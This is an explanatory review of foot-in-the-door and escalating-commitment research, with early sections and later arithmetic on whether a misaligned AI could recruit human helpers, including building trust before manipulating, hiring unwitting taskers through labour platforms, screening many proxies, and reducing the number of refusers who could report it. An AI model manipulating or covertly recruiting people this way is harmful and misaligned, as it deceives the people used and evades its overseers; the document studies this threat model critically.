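# From Small Requests to Costly Acts: Foot-in-the-Door, Escalating Commitment and the Limits of Step-by-Step Influence

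## The claim that small requests lead to large ones

Foot-in-the-door is a compliance technique in which the requester asks for something small first, so that a larger request is more likely to succeed later. The name comes from door-to-door salesmen, who kept a door from closing with one foot while they continued their pitch. Psychologists have studied the technique since the 1960s, and fundraisers and campaigners use it routinely. A related literature, on escalation of commitment, concerns people who keep putting money or effort into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. Both literatures contribute to the common idea that people gradually slide into acts they would have refused at the outset.

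In an invented example, Ruth works in the dispatch office of a company that sells laboratory chemicals. On a forum for birdwatchers, a stranger asks her which days the couriers call at her industrial estate, and she tells him. Two weeks later, when they are on friendly terms, he asks her to take in a parcel for him and post it on, which takes up her lunch hour. A month after that, he asks her to release an order to a customer whose licence check has not come through. Her company's rules forbid this, and she could lose her job over it.

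The last request, the one the stranger wanted from the start, is the target request. The whole chain is a request sequence, which can have any number of steps; the basic foot-in-the-door design has two. The claim is that Ruth is more likely to release the order than she would have been had the stranger asked on the first day. Because this is a comparison, her releasing the order would not be enough to establish the claim. She may bend rules for any pleasant stranger, in which case the sequence identified her as such a person but did not change her. Identifying people in this way is called screening below.

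The claim also has a weak and a strong version, which people who cite the research often treat as the same. The weak version is that agreeing to a small favour makes people somewhat more likely to agree to a somewhat larger one. The strong version, which does not follow from the weak one, is that enough small steps can bring ordinary people to commit costly, illegal or harmful acts.

### Why the question matters for AI

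The strong version comes up in arguments about AI because a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would need people's help. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, such a system would have to rely on people to act in the physical world and on human industry for its energy and hardware. Recruiting people would be risky, since some are harder to persuade than others and an attempt on the wrong person could leak part of the plan. The system might therefore build up considerable trust before it begins to manipulate anyone. It might only nudge somebody who is already choosing between two actions, or copy the methods spies and criminals use to gain influence without leaving much of a trace.

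This is close to a request sequence, and its attraction is that a small request reveals little. If Ruth will not say when the couriers come, the stranger has lost nothing and she has nothing to report, but if he starts with the unlicensed order, she may well ring the police. The paper's support is an analogy with how easily an intelligent adult can talk a child into something against the child's interest, together with tests of how persuasive chatbots are in conversation. Neither is direct evidence that small favours lead to grave ones.

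An AI could also gain helpers without a slow approach. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them and simply asking. It compares this to crime bosses running their empires from prison. It also gives the example of users who protested when OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a chatbot model with a habit of flattering people. Those users acted without a series of escalating requests, but they only complained, which took little effort.

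Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, takes the paid route further. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) can use a credit card and an account on a labour-hire platform to hire, message and pay people. Krook calls these people taskers and likens the agent to the planner in a heist film, who may be the only one to know the whole plan and gives the others instructions as they need them. A tasker may have no idea that the job is part of a crime. One person might rent a post box and another collect a parcel, each having agreed only to an errand. This is a serious rival to the step-by-step route as an account of how an AI might obtain physical help, because people who don't know they are assisting a crime don't need to be gradually committed to it.

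RentAHuman is already a marketplace of this sort, where AI agents can post jobs for people. Krook quotes one job that involved handing a man a cold Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club at 7:30 p.m. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, other jobs included $100 for holding up a sign that an AI had paid for and $5 for photographs; the outlet thought the platform was probably a gimmick. Gizmodo's *Rent-a-Human Site Lets AI Agents Hire an IRL Set of Opposable Thumbs* doubted that agents acting on their own had set the tasks, and noted that the sign job was a competition with three paid winners. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but this figure, which is its own, does not show how many of those people have ever done a job. The jobs that Krook and the two outlets describe are errands or stunts that take about an hour.

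Hiring someone is harder when they are bound to know that the act is wrong. Ruth knows the licence rule, and no wording of the job would hide it from her. Someone who wants her in particular, because she has the login, must overcome her refusal with money, threats or gradually increasing requests. The psychology of small requests concerns the last of these methods.

A requester who can approach very many people can also screen them, which would work even if nobody's mind ever changed. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an AI that backs many human proxies and then gives more support to those who make progress. The post includes a friend's objection that people, unlike a piece of software, adapt to new tricks and to strange events they cannot explain. It answers by pointing to dictators who took power anyway. These examples are all successes, and the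 post concedes that most people with such ambitions fail.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams using simple tools, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that persuasion has a high "irreducible error", meaning that much of the outcome depends on chance, and that skilled humans are already near the limit of what anyone can achieve. They also object to the tests cited against their view. In some, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, while in others they stood to give up a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity voluntarily.

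That objection to the tests is good, and it applies equally to much of the older work on small requests. The prediction compares machines with trained humans, who do sometimes talk people into ruinous or criminal acts, so an AI that merely matched them could still do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are unsure how much to allow for limited human patience. Patience matters a great deal when the method is to wait weeks between favours, and a program could keep up thousands of slowly developing acquaintances at once.

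A reply on LessWrong, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, had already predicted that events would falsify Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts about persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then reported four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. The idea that humans are near the limit of persuasiveness in general therefore looks weak. But giving to a children's charity is the sort of act that Narayanan and Kapoor had set aside as one people perform willingly, so their narrower prediction, about acts against self-interest, remains open.

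### Growing requests and failing courses

Two other techniques also use more than one step. In door-in-the-face, the requester first asks for something so large that the other person refuses, then retreats to the target request. The stranger might ask Ruth for a year of customer files and then settle for one early dispatch. In the low-ball, the requester gets agreement to a deal and reveals its drawbacks afterwards. Ruth would promise to send the order and only then learn about the licence. Two terms recur in psychologists' explanations of why such methods succeed or fail. Self-perception is the theory that people infer what they are like from their own behaviour, so Ruth might come to see herself as the stranger's helpful friend. Reactance is the resistance that arises when people feel pressure on their freedom to refuse.

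Escalation of commitment differs from foot-in-the-door, though journalists and some psychologists treat them as the same process. Escalation needs no requester. A manager who has spent two million pounds on a warehouse system that does not work may spend a third million because stopping would mean admitting the loss of the first two. The pressure comes from the manager's own earlier decisions and from bad news about them. In foot-in-the-door, somebody else makes growing requests, and the earlier steps need not have gone badly or required much; Ruth's first answer took her ten seconds. The two can occur together. A fraud victim who pays one "release fee" after another to free a promised inheritance faces both a person who keeps asking and her own mounting losses. Nobody can tell from such a case alone which of the two processes was at work.

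### Five tiers of cost

The weak and strong versions of the claim differ in how much is at stake, so each result needs a label for how serious the act was, taken from the five compliance tiers below. The ordering of the tiers is this reference's own, and no psychologist has validated it as a scale.

| Tier | What the person gives or risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A trivial favour | Telling a stranger which days the couriers call |
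| 2 | An hour or a modest sum | Posting on a parcel in a lunch break |
| 3 | A large personal sacrifice | Handing over one's savings to a group |
| 4 | Breaking a rule or law at personal risk | Releasing an order without the required licence check |
| 5 | Serious harm to others | Disabling a fire alarm in an occupied building |

The tiers are based on the kind of cost, and a person's reluctance will not always match them. Many people would rather bend a rule at work than give up their savings, and Ruth's stranger goes straight from tier 2 to tier 4. The table is mainly useful for keeping a finding from being applied to tiers the study didn't test. An experiment in which people agreed to put up a poster is evidence about tier 1 or 2, however large the difference between the groups.

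### How researchers measure compliance

To test the stranger's method on something harmless, researchers might use two hours of unpaid help in a charity shop as the target request. They recruit 200 people and randomly assign them to two groups of 100. The first group gets a small request, such as signing a petition, and then the shop request a week later. The control group gets only the shop request. Its results show what share of people would have agreed anyway, which is missing from Ruth's story. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally obliging to begin with. The first group's results must include everyone who refused the petition, or the researchers would be comparing obliging people with everybody.

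If 30% of the first group and 20% of the control group agree, the rate ratio is 30% divided by 20%, or 1.5. A ratio of 1.0 means no difference, and one below 1.0 means the small request made people less likely to agree.

Researchers who pool many experiments often use another measure, the effect size r. This is a correlation between treatment (which group a person was in) and outcome (whether the person agreed). It runs from 0, for no effect, to 1, where the group settles the answer completely; a minus sign marks a sequence that backfired. When both things are simple either-or matters, r comes from the four counts. Here these are 30 who agreed and 70 who refused after the petition, and 20 who agreed and 80 who refused without it:

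r = (30 × 80 − 70 × 20) / √(100 × 100 × 50 × 150) ≈ .12

The numbers under the root are the sizes of the two groups and the totals who agreed and refused. Psychologists conventionally call an r of about .1 small. In this example, that is ten extra helpers in every hundred people, which would be useful to a charity shop.

The rate ratio and r can give different impressions of an effect's size when the act is rare. If 3 people in 100 comply after a sequence and 1 in 100 without it, the rate ratio is 3.0 while r is only about .07. (In groups of 100, a gap of two people could easily be chance, but the same rates in groups of ten thousand would give the same two figures.) A sequence that fails 97 times in 100 is a poor tool for persuading one particular person, but a requester who can write to 100,000 people would get 3,000 helpers instead of the 1,000 a direct request would bring. Much of the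 disagreement about whether a small effect matters comes from having different requesters in mind.

A further distinction is between verbal compliance, which is agreeing to a request, and behavioural compliance, which is carrying it out. Someone who says on the telephone that she will come to the shop on Saturday has complied verbally, but researchers learn whether she followed through only if someone checks at the shop. Verbal compliance is much easier to measure, so many experiments stop there. The gap between the two may be modest at tiers 1 and 2. It is very likely wider for illegal or dangerous acts, because people have time to become frightened between agreeing and acting.

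### The kinds of evidence and the tiers they reach

Most controlled research on foot-in-the-door concerns tiers 1 and 2. It consists of field experiments, in which householders or passers-by receive requests without knowing they are in a study, and meta-analyses, which combine the results of many such experiments into one estimate. Far fewer studies test more demanding requests, which come closer to tier 3.

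Psychologists cannot ask people to commit grave harm, so they have relied on pretence to study tier 5. In the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram began in the 1960s, participants believed they were giving another person increasingly strong electric shocks, but the other person was an actor. Experiments on cheating involve real rule-breaking for small gains, which falls partly within tier 4 but carries little of its danger. Investment experiments, the main source on escalation of commitment, often use imaginary budgets, so participants lose no real money.

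Studies outside the laboratory involve real sacrifices but lack control groups. Follow-up studies of recruits to demanding religious groups record sacrifices at tier 3, and because the researchers count the people who drifted away as well as those who stayed, they can calculate a dropout rate for each stage. Case reports of frauds, hoaxes and paid sabotage reach tiers 4 and 5, but they usually start from people who complied and give little information about how many others ignored the same approach. In the newest studies a machine makes the requests, and so far the controlled ones have mainly tested minor acts such as small donations.

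## Why one yes might lead to another

Psychologists have offered several reasons why someone who has granted a small request might grant a larger one, and some of these also explain why the person might refuse. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, sorted the research into six processes: self-perception, reactance, conformity, consistency, attributions and commitment. He argued that their combined effects account for the experiments in which the technique worked and for those in which it failed or lowered compliance. But because some of these processes raise compliance and others lower it, together they can fit almost any result after the fact. The account is therefore informative only where it specifies in advance which processes will dominate.

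### Finding out what sort of person one is

According to *Commitment and Consistency* (Isenberg and Brauer, 2022), self-perception remains the most popular explanation. A woman who signs a petition without being paid or threatened concludes that she signed because she is helpful, and agreeing to a larger request then fits how she sees herself.

An outside reason for the first yes should therefore weaken the effect. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, paid some participants $1 to sign a petition on homelessness. The paid signers were less likely than unpaid ones to see themselves as altruistic, and two days later they agreed less often to work on a canned food drive. Participants whom the researchers had called helpful were more likely to see themselves as altruistic and agreed more often to work on the drive.

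The theory also implies that people should learn something about themselves when they refuse a request. In *To comply or not comply* (1975), Snyder and Cunningham asked 30 people to answer eight questions in a telephone survey, which almost anyone would do, and 32 others to answer fifty, which almost nobody would. A different public service organisation then asked both groups to answer thirty questions. About 52% agreed after the small request and 22% after refusing the large one, compared with 33% in a control group that received only the thirty-question request.

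The design is neat because nearly everyone agrees to answer eight questions and nearly everyone refuses fifty. The first request therefore doesn't separate one kind of person from another, and any difference between the groups should come from the request changing people. The reported rate for the small-request group, 51.9%, is impossible with 30 people but matches 14 out of 27, so the count seems to leave out three. If those three refused the eight questions and belong in the total, the rate drops to 47%. With groups this small, chance could explain the gap between either group and a control group of about thirty, but it is a less likely explanation for the 30-point gap between the two groups.

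The low rate after a refusal is the opposite of what door-in-the-face is supposed to achieve. A likely reason is that the second survey came from a different organisation. Neither organisation had reduced its request, so the person on the telephone had received no concession that they might feel obliged to return.

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether a changed self-image produces the extra compliance. Burger and Caldwell used a mediation analysis to test whether the treatment affected compliance by changing people's self-ratings, and the result supported the theory. Gorassini and Olson (1995) also changed how helpful people rated themselves, but in two experiments the new ratings did not predict who granted the large request. A 1990 field experiment, *Self‐Inference and the Foot‐in‐the‐Door Technique*, varied the size of the first request and whether people carried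 it out or only agreed to it. On a strict reading of the theory, doing more should teach people more about themselves, but neither variation was related to their attitudes or later compliance. These results are still compatible with a looser idea, that people infer something about themselves from having agreed at all.

Dolinski (2009), in *People in a freezer*, raised two other objections. Experiments had so far found a change in self-image only when researchers measured it straight after the first request, and he suspected that answering a questionnaire about their altruism might itself change how participants saw themselves. He also pointed out that the theory assumes nobody else asks participants for anything between the two requests. To check this, he had twelve female students keep a diary of requests for four days. They received an average of 9.3 a day and granted 76% of them. In a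 second study, twelve students, half of them men, sent a text message each time somebody asked them for something. They received an average of 11.8 requests a day and granted 62%.

Dolinski cites an average gap of 4.4 days between the two requests in published experiments. At the diary's rate, a participant would receive about 41 other requests in that time, granting 31 and refusing 10, as would someone in the control group. If every small yes made people see themselves as more helpful, and every no undid it, their self-image would change back and forth several times a day. Dolinski thinks this is unlikely because most people's self-image is stable.

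Two samples of twelve students cannot establish how often people receive requests, and many of the requests in their diaries were trivial, such as a stranger asking the time. Perhaps nobody draws conclusions about her character from that. Dolinski considers the related defence that only similar requests count, so signing a petition on homelessness would affect how someone responds to a food drive but telling a stranger the time would not. He answers that one of the original 1966 experiments found a strong effect even when the two requests had little in common, and that a general trait such as altruism should not depend on similarity. His evidence weakens the best-known explanation of the effect but does not challenge the effect itself.

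The theory may also hold for only some people. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked some undergraduates to sign a letter to the president about aid for the homeless, and telephoned all of them a few days later about a food drive. Signing the letter made students with a clear, settled idea of who they were more likely to agree to the second request, and made the other students less likely to. A second study with another charitable cause found the same pattern. *Self‐concept clarity and responsiveness to false feedback* (2007) found something similar without a sequence of requests. Hearing that they were helpful made people with a clear view of their own helpfulness more likely to assist someone who had dropped some pamphlets, but had no effect on the others.

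Burger and Guadagno's results suggest that a small first request would backfire with many unsure and suggestible people, which fits poorly with the common view that they are the easiest to influence step by step.

### What else a first request sets in motion

Reactance usually works against the requester, and so does reciprocity, the expectation that favours are returned. If Ruth has just posted a parcel for the stranger, it is his turn to do something for her, and a second request on the same day may feel like pressure. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied whether the larger request came at once or two days later and whether the same person made it. In three of the four combinations, more people complied than in a control group that heard only the large request. Isenberg and Brauer report that a new requester and a longer gap generally work better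 than the same person asking again immediately. They also report that people are more likely to agree when told they are free to refuse, as one would expect if a sense of pressure is part of what holds them back.

Conformity can make people more or less likely to agree, because they often learn from a request what others do, and whatever most people do seems normal. But when Gorassini and Olson told people that everyone else was also doing the small favour, those people rated themselves as less helpful, presumably because agreeing was nothing special. If a stranger assures Ruth that everybody on the estate takes in parcels for him, she may agree more readily, though the favour may do less to prepare her for the next one.

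The need for consistency is a wish to act in line with what one has already done, and it doesn't require a new view of oneself. Ruth may feel that it would be odd to help twice and refuse the third time. This process generally helps the requester, but people differ in how much they care about consistency. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) cites earlier findings that a strong preference for consistency can strengthen the foot-in-the-door effect, and that too short a delay between the requests can weaken it.

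Attributions are the explanations people give for their own and other people's behaviour. The $1 payment may have given signers a ready explanation for signing that did not involve their character. People also explain the requester's behaviour. If Ruth decides that the stranger is friendly because he likes birds, her past favours make her more inclined to help him again, but if she decides that he befriended her to get at the chemicals, she will see those favours as evidence against him.

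Commitment is the sense of being tied to a course by an act already taken. It usually helps the requester, and Isenberg and Brauer say it is stronger when the act was public, freely chosen, active and impossible to undo. The evidence on active commitment is mixed, since the 1990 field experiment found no difference between people who had carried out the first request and people who had only agreed to it.

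### When the target request is grave

Each process implies a different outcome when the target request is costly, illegal or out of character. The entries in the right-hand column below are inferences from how each process works. The experiments behind the middle column used tier 1 and 2 requests such as surveys, petitions and food drives.

| Process | With mild requests | When the target is costly, illegal or out of character |
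|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | Helps after a yes, hinders after a no | Helps little: a person who sees herself as helpful need not see herself as a lawbreaker |
| Reciprocity and reactance | Hinder, mostly when the same person asks again at once | Hinder more: the jump in size makes the pressure obvious |
| Conformity | Either way | Hinders, unless she belongs to a group in which the act is normal |
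| Consistency needs | Help with people who value consistency | Pull both ways: a few recent favours against years of keeping the rule |
| Attributions | Either way | Hinder once the requester's purpose is plain |
| Commitment | Helps, especially when the act was public | Helps if earlier steps tied her to the same cause; secrecy takes away the public part |

Most of these forecasts are bad for the requester, and self-perception theory has a built-in limit. Greenwald (1975), comparing it with rival theories, quotes the condition that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour only when "internal cues" are weak or ambiguous. Most people have no firm view about answering eight survey questions, but Ruth has one about releasing chemicals without a licence check, so she doesn't need to infer it from her past favours.

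*Dissonance and self-perception* (1977) tested a more exact boundary between the two explanations. It proposed that self-perception explains attitude change when people act within the range of positions they already find acceptable. Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having done something that conflicts with one's beliefs, explains it when they act outside that range. The experimenters had people commit themselves to a position and gave some of them something external to blame for any discomfort. Among those given something to blame, people who had endorsed a position they rejected did not change their attitudes, which suggests that discomfort normally causes the change. People who had endorsed an acceptable position changed their attitudes anyway.

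Dissonance arises once a person has acted, or at least committed to acting. It can lead Ruth to justify an unlicensed order she has already released, and perhaps to release the next one, but it does not explain why she would release the first.

A defender of the strong version could reply that the steps need never leave the acceptable range, because the range itself moves. Ruth posts a parcel, then forwards one with a vague customs form, then one with a false form, and each is only a little worse than the last. That is coherent, and it is probably the best case for a gradual slide. It depends on each yes shifting the range by at least as much as the next request needs, which the experiments with surveys and food drives did not measure. (Where the earlier steps have also cost her something, the pull of sunk costs may come into it, and that belongs with escalation of commitment.)

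### Changing people and finding them

All six processes describe something that happens inside a person. A sequence can also look effective when nothing has happened inside anyone.

Suppose 300 people in a group of 1,000 are obliging by temperament. Of these, 90% would sign a petition and 50% would give two hours to a charity shop. Of the other 700, 40% would sign and 10% would help in the shop. If signing changes nobody, 550 people sign, and 163 of them (30%) agree to help in the shop when the campaigner asks. Of the 450 who declined to sign, only 57 (13%) agree. The signers agree more often only because more of them were obliging to begin with, but the campaigner would naturally and wrongly conclude that signing had more than doubled people's willingness to help.

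If he had asked all 1,000 people directly, the same 163 and 57 people would have agreed, 220 in total. A randomised experiment with a direct-request control group would have revealed his mistake, because both groups would contain about the same share of obliging people and about 22% of each would agree. Comparing signers with non-signers of the same age, sex and income would not have revealed it, because researchers can't match people on a trait they haven't measured, in this case obligingness.

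In Gorassini and Olson's study, women rated themselves as more helpful than men did before the experiment. That existing difference predicted who granted the large request, but the changes the researchers induced did not.

Screening is still useful to the requester. By approaching only the signers about the shop, the campaigner loses 57 helpers but avoids 393 refusals. For a charity that is probably not worthwhile, since a refusal does it almost no harm. But when the target request is a crime, everyone who refuses becomes a witness, and avoiding those refusals might be well worth losing a quarter of the possible helpers. Screening can never yield more people than asking everybody directly, though. Only a sequence that changes people can do that.

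### The arithmetic of a longer sequence

Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 would commit a certain illegal act if a stranger asked outright. The number is invented. Suppose also that one small request beforehand multiplies it by 1.47, a rate ratio from pooled experiments whose source comes up with the other pooled results. The share rises to about 1.5 in 1,000. With n earlier requests, each multiplying the share by the same amount, the formula is

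share = (1 / 1,000) × 1.47ⁿ

and for n = 4 it gives 4.7 in 1,000.

The assumption that the ratios multiply is untested. It cannot hold indefinitely, because eighteen such steps would put the share above 100%, and it may fail much earlier. Perhaps only the first yes has an effect, and the share stays at 1.5 in 1,000 however many favours follow. Perhaps each step adds half as much as the one before (ratios of 1.47, then about 1.24, 1.12 and 1.06), which gives 2.1 in 1,000. Or perhaps resentment sets in after the first step, and each of the other three multiplies the share by 0.8. The share would then be 0.75 in 1,000, and the requester would have done better to ask outright.

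People also drop out along the way. If 70% of those still taking part agree at each of five steps, only about 17% (0.7⁵) complete all five.

Even if the favours change nobody, dropping out and screening together can produce almost exactly the same result as multiplication. Suppose 1,000 people face four small requests and 70% of those remaining accept each one, leaving 240 to hear the target request. If those 240 include the one person in 1,000 who would have agreed from the start, their rate of agreement is 1 in 240, or 4.2 in 1,000. A recruiter who recorded only those last conversations would find that his step-by-step approach worked four times as well as asking outright, which is close to what four multiplications predict.

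If the four favours had raised the share who agreed to 4.7 in every 1,000 people approached, all of those who agreed would be among the 240. About one in fifty of the 240 would then agree, compared with one in 240 under screening alone. An experiment would have to detect this fivefold difference, and because the act is so rare, it would need thousands of people in each group.

### A million people

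The table applies the multiplying assumption, which is the favourable one for the requester, to a million people.

| Small requests before the target | Share who comply | Compliers in a million | More than by asking outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 1,000 | – |
| One | 0.15% | 1,470 | 470 |
| Two | 0.22% | 2,161 | 1,161 |
| Four | 0.47% | 4,669 | 3,669 |

In the bottom row more than 99.5% of people still refuse. The four favours have raised each person's chance of complying by less than four in a thousand. A recruiter who can get to know fifty people in a year would expect 0.05 accomplices by asking outright and 0.23 after four favours each, so he most likely ends the year with none. With a million people, the same increase gives him more than 3,600 extra accomplices.

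Asking more people can also replace the sequence of requests. Making one small request first yields 470 extra compliers per million people, and asking another 470,000 people outright would yield just as many. When messages cost almost nothing, lengthening the mailing list by about half works as well as making the small request first, and it takes less time.

The sequence does, however, reduce the number of people who could report the requester. If he asks a million people outright to commit a crime, 999,000 of them refuse. If he first asks for four favours, and 70% of those asked accept each one, about 240,000 people hear the criminal proposal and some 235,000 refuse it, roughly three quarters fewer witnesses. But those who refuse have weeks of his messages to show the police, and if one in a thousand did so, he would face 235 reports.

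## The first experiments and their replications

*Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) reported the two experiments that introduced foot-in-the-door to psychology. Both took place in Palo Alto, California, and 261 of the 268 participants were women. The second experiment, about a lawn sign, is the famous one, but the first is more useful for deciding whether a small request changes people or only identifies those who were already willing, because the researchers reported how the women who refused it responded to the larger request.

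### The household survey

For the first experiment, the researchers picked 156 housewives at random from the telephone directory. A caller from the "California Consumers' Group" asked one group to answer some questions about household soaps, then questioned those who agreed. He asked a second group the same thing, but told the women who agreed that he was only lining up respondents and would contact them if needed. He described his organisation and its survey to a third group without asking for anything.

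Three days later all these women received another call, and a fourth group received its first. All four groups heard the same target request, to let five or six men from the organisation's staff into the house for two hours to count and classify the household products.

| First call | Agreed to the visit | Share | Rate ratio against no first call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer the survey, followed by the questions | 19 of 36 | 52.8% | 2.38 |
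| Request to answer the survey, but no questions | 12 of 36 | 33.3% | 1.50 |
| Description of the organisation, no request | 10 of 36 | 27.8% | 1.25 |
| None | 8 of 36 | 22.2% | – |

(Four groups of 36 make 144. The other twelve women were presumably ones the caller failed to reach a second time.)

If the survey made no difference, chance would produce a gap as wide as 19 to 8 only about once in a hundred such experiments. The size of the effect is much less certain. With 36 women in each group, the result is compatible with a true difference of anywhere from 9 to 52 percentage points. Chance could easily explain the two middle groups' small leads over the women who received no first call.

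Even the gap between the women who answered the questions and those who only agreed to, 19 against 12, would arise by chance about one time in ten. The experiment therefore suggests, but does not establish, that doing a favour matters more than agreeing to do it. Fish and Kaplan (1974), in *Does a “Foot-in-the-Door” Get You in or out?*, followed up the idea with 151 people. They expected people to be more willing to grant a second request after a first favour that took some effort, and less willing after a nearly effortless one, as if the small act had taken the place of the larger one. Willingness did fall after the nearly effortless favours, but it did not rise after the others. The 1990 field experiment also counts against the idea, since it found no difference between carrying out a first request and only agreeing to it.

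The result may also have a more mundane explanation. A woman who has answered a few questions about soap has some reason to think that the consumer group is real and does what it claims to do, so letting six of its men into her kitchen is a smaller risk than it would be without the earlier call. If the first call only gave her information about the requester and did not change how she saw herself, the advantage should vanish when somebody else makes the second request. Freedman and Fraser's other experiment tests this.

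### Who said yes

Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a post on the publisher's psychology blog, notes that only about two thirds of the women asked to answer the survey agreed, and that none of those who refused later accepted the home visit. All 19 acceptances in the first group therefore came from about 24 of its 36 women, a rate of about 79%.

The randomised comparison is between 53% and the 22% who agreed when asked directly. A consumer group that kept records only of the women it had surveyed would instead compare that 79% with the 22%, and conclude that the survey had made people 3.6 times as willing.

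A rough calculation can separate the effect of screening from that of change. If the survey had changed nobody, about 8 women in the first group would have accepted the visit, as in the group with no first call. If all 8 were among the 24 who answered the questions, screening alone could have raised the apparent acceptance rate from 22% of the whole group to 33% of those 24. In fact 19 accepted, 11 more than this, and those 11 are the evidence that the first request changed people. In the group that heard no questions, 12 of about 24 said yes, only 4 more than expected from screening alone, which could well be due to chance.

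About 24 women across the two groups refused the survey, and none of them agreed to the home visit. If they had agreed at the same rate as women who received no first call, about five would have said yes. Perhaps women who won't discuss soap with a stranger would have refused the visit anyway. Or refusing once may have made it easier to refuse again, as Snyder and Cunningham's results with fifty survey questions suggest. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because nobody asked the refusers for the visit without first asking them for the survey.

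It hardly matters to the requester which is true. No woman who refused the survey agreed to the large request, so the caller could have dropped those women without losing any acceptances. When he asked 36 women directly, 28 refused the large request. If he had asked only the women who answered the survey, about 5 would have refused. But the survey was about soap, and the study doesn't show that refusing a harmless favour predicts refusing a criminal one.

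### The lawn sign

In the second experiment, the researchers went door to door, approaching every third or fourth home on blocks in several neighbourhoods. They assigned each block at random to one of five conditions. In four of these they began with a small request, asking residents either to put a three-inch sign in a window or to sign a petition to California's senators. The cause was either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. In the fifth condition they made no first request.

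Two weeks later a different requester, who did not know which condition a household was in, made a much larger request, to put a big, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. The sign would hide most of the house.

Of the residents first asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76.0% agreed to the large request. The rates were 47.8%, 47.6% and 47.4% in the other three groups that received a first request, and 16.7% among residents who heard only the large request. These percentages fit counts of 19 out of 25, 11 of 23, 10 of 21, 9 of 19 and 4 of 24, and the group sizes add up to the 112 people in the analysis.

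The rate ratio for the best group is 4.6, and r is about .59. In the other three groups together, 30 of 63 people agreed, which gives a ratio of 2.9 and an r of about .28. People were clearly more likely to agree when the first request matched the large one in both cause and form, but matching in only one was no better than matching in neither. No simple theory in which similarity helps by degrees would predict this.

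The group with no match at all is the most relevant to gradual influence. Those residents had considered a petition about the beauty of California, and a stranger then asked them to block the view of their house for the sake of road safety. They agreed almost three times as often as people who had received no earlier request. This counts against the explanation that people in the first experiment agreed because they trusted the requester, since here the second requester was someone new. If the result held generally, a stranger trying to influence Ruth would not need to keep to one subject, or even to one identity.

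The experiment relies on very few people, though. Every comparison uses the same 24 households that received only the large request, and 4 acceptances out of 24 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 36%. With two more acceptances, the rate would have been 25%, and the best group's rate would have been 3.0 times as high instead of 4.6. Assigning whole blocks also weakens the test, because neighbours tend to resemble one another in income, age and outlook, and may talk about the man with the sign. The 112 households therefore provide less information than 112 people assigned individually would, and how much less depends on the number of blocks.

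### The story as textbooks tell it

O'Reilly's *COMMITMENT*, an extract from the popular book *Artful Persuasion*, describes only two groups of residents. In one, 83% refused the sign, and in the other, 76% accepted it after a request to display a tiny one. Both figures are right, but the experiment had five groups, and 76% was the highest acceptance rate. A reader of the extract would expect a small favour to raise agreement from a sixth of people to three quarters, but in three of the four groups that received a first request, agreement rose to just under half.

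A third of the women in the soap experiment refused the small request, although it is commonly believed that almost everybody grants it. In a W. W. Norton textbook, which includes the 1966 paper among its citations for the technique, the first request is described as one "to which nearly everyone complies". For the lawn sign, Freedman and Fraser reported only that acceptance of the first request differed little between the four groups, and Macmillan Learning could find no overall rate in the paper. Without that rate, it is impossible to say how many of the 76% had taken the small sign and how many had turned it down.

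The same post calls it surprising that Freedman and Fraser kept the refusers in their percentages, since the technique is supposed to work through agreement to the first request. It concludes that the published figures understate how often people comply after agreeing to that request. This is arithmetically correct, as the 79% shows, but the 53% is still the better guide to what a requester gains by starting small.

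Macmillan's textbook section *Compliance* calls the technique remarkably effective and says it often doubles or even triples the share of people who agree to a moderate request. That fits the 1966 paper it cites, where the ratio of agreement with the technique to agreement without it was 2.4 in the first experiment and 2.9 or more in the second. "Often" is harder to defend, because pooled experiments yield a ratio nearer 1.5.

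Both experiments measured only whether people agreed to the larger request, since no men searched anyone's cupboards and no sign went up. Ten years later, psychologists could name only two studies of the technique that had checked whether people carried out the larger request. In one of them, by Cialdini and Ascani in 1976, the technique had not worked.

Freedman and Fraser limited their result to uncontroversial good causes. Hardly anyone opposes careful driving or a beautiful California, so the first request met little resistance, and agreeing to the second meant going further in a direction people already approved of. Putting up with an unsightly lawn for a week or a two-hour inventory of the cupboards belongs in tier 2.

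### Repeating the calls in Poland and Ukraine

Psychologists have run many conceptual replications of foot-in-the-door, which test the same idea with new requests, but very few direct replications, which repeat an experiment with the original procedure. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2020) reports repetitions of the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine, first in 2003 and again in 2013.

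In 2003 the small request raised compliance in Ukraine but had no detectable effect in Poland. In 2013 it had no statistically significant effect in either country, and people had become less willing to comply overall. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski add that no later study had matched the size of Freedman and Fraser's effect.

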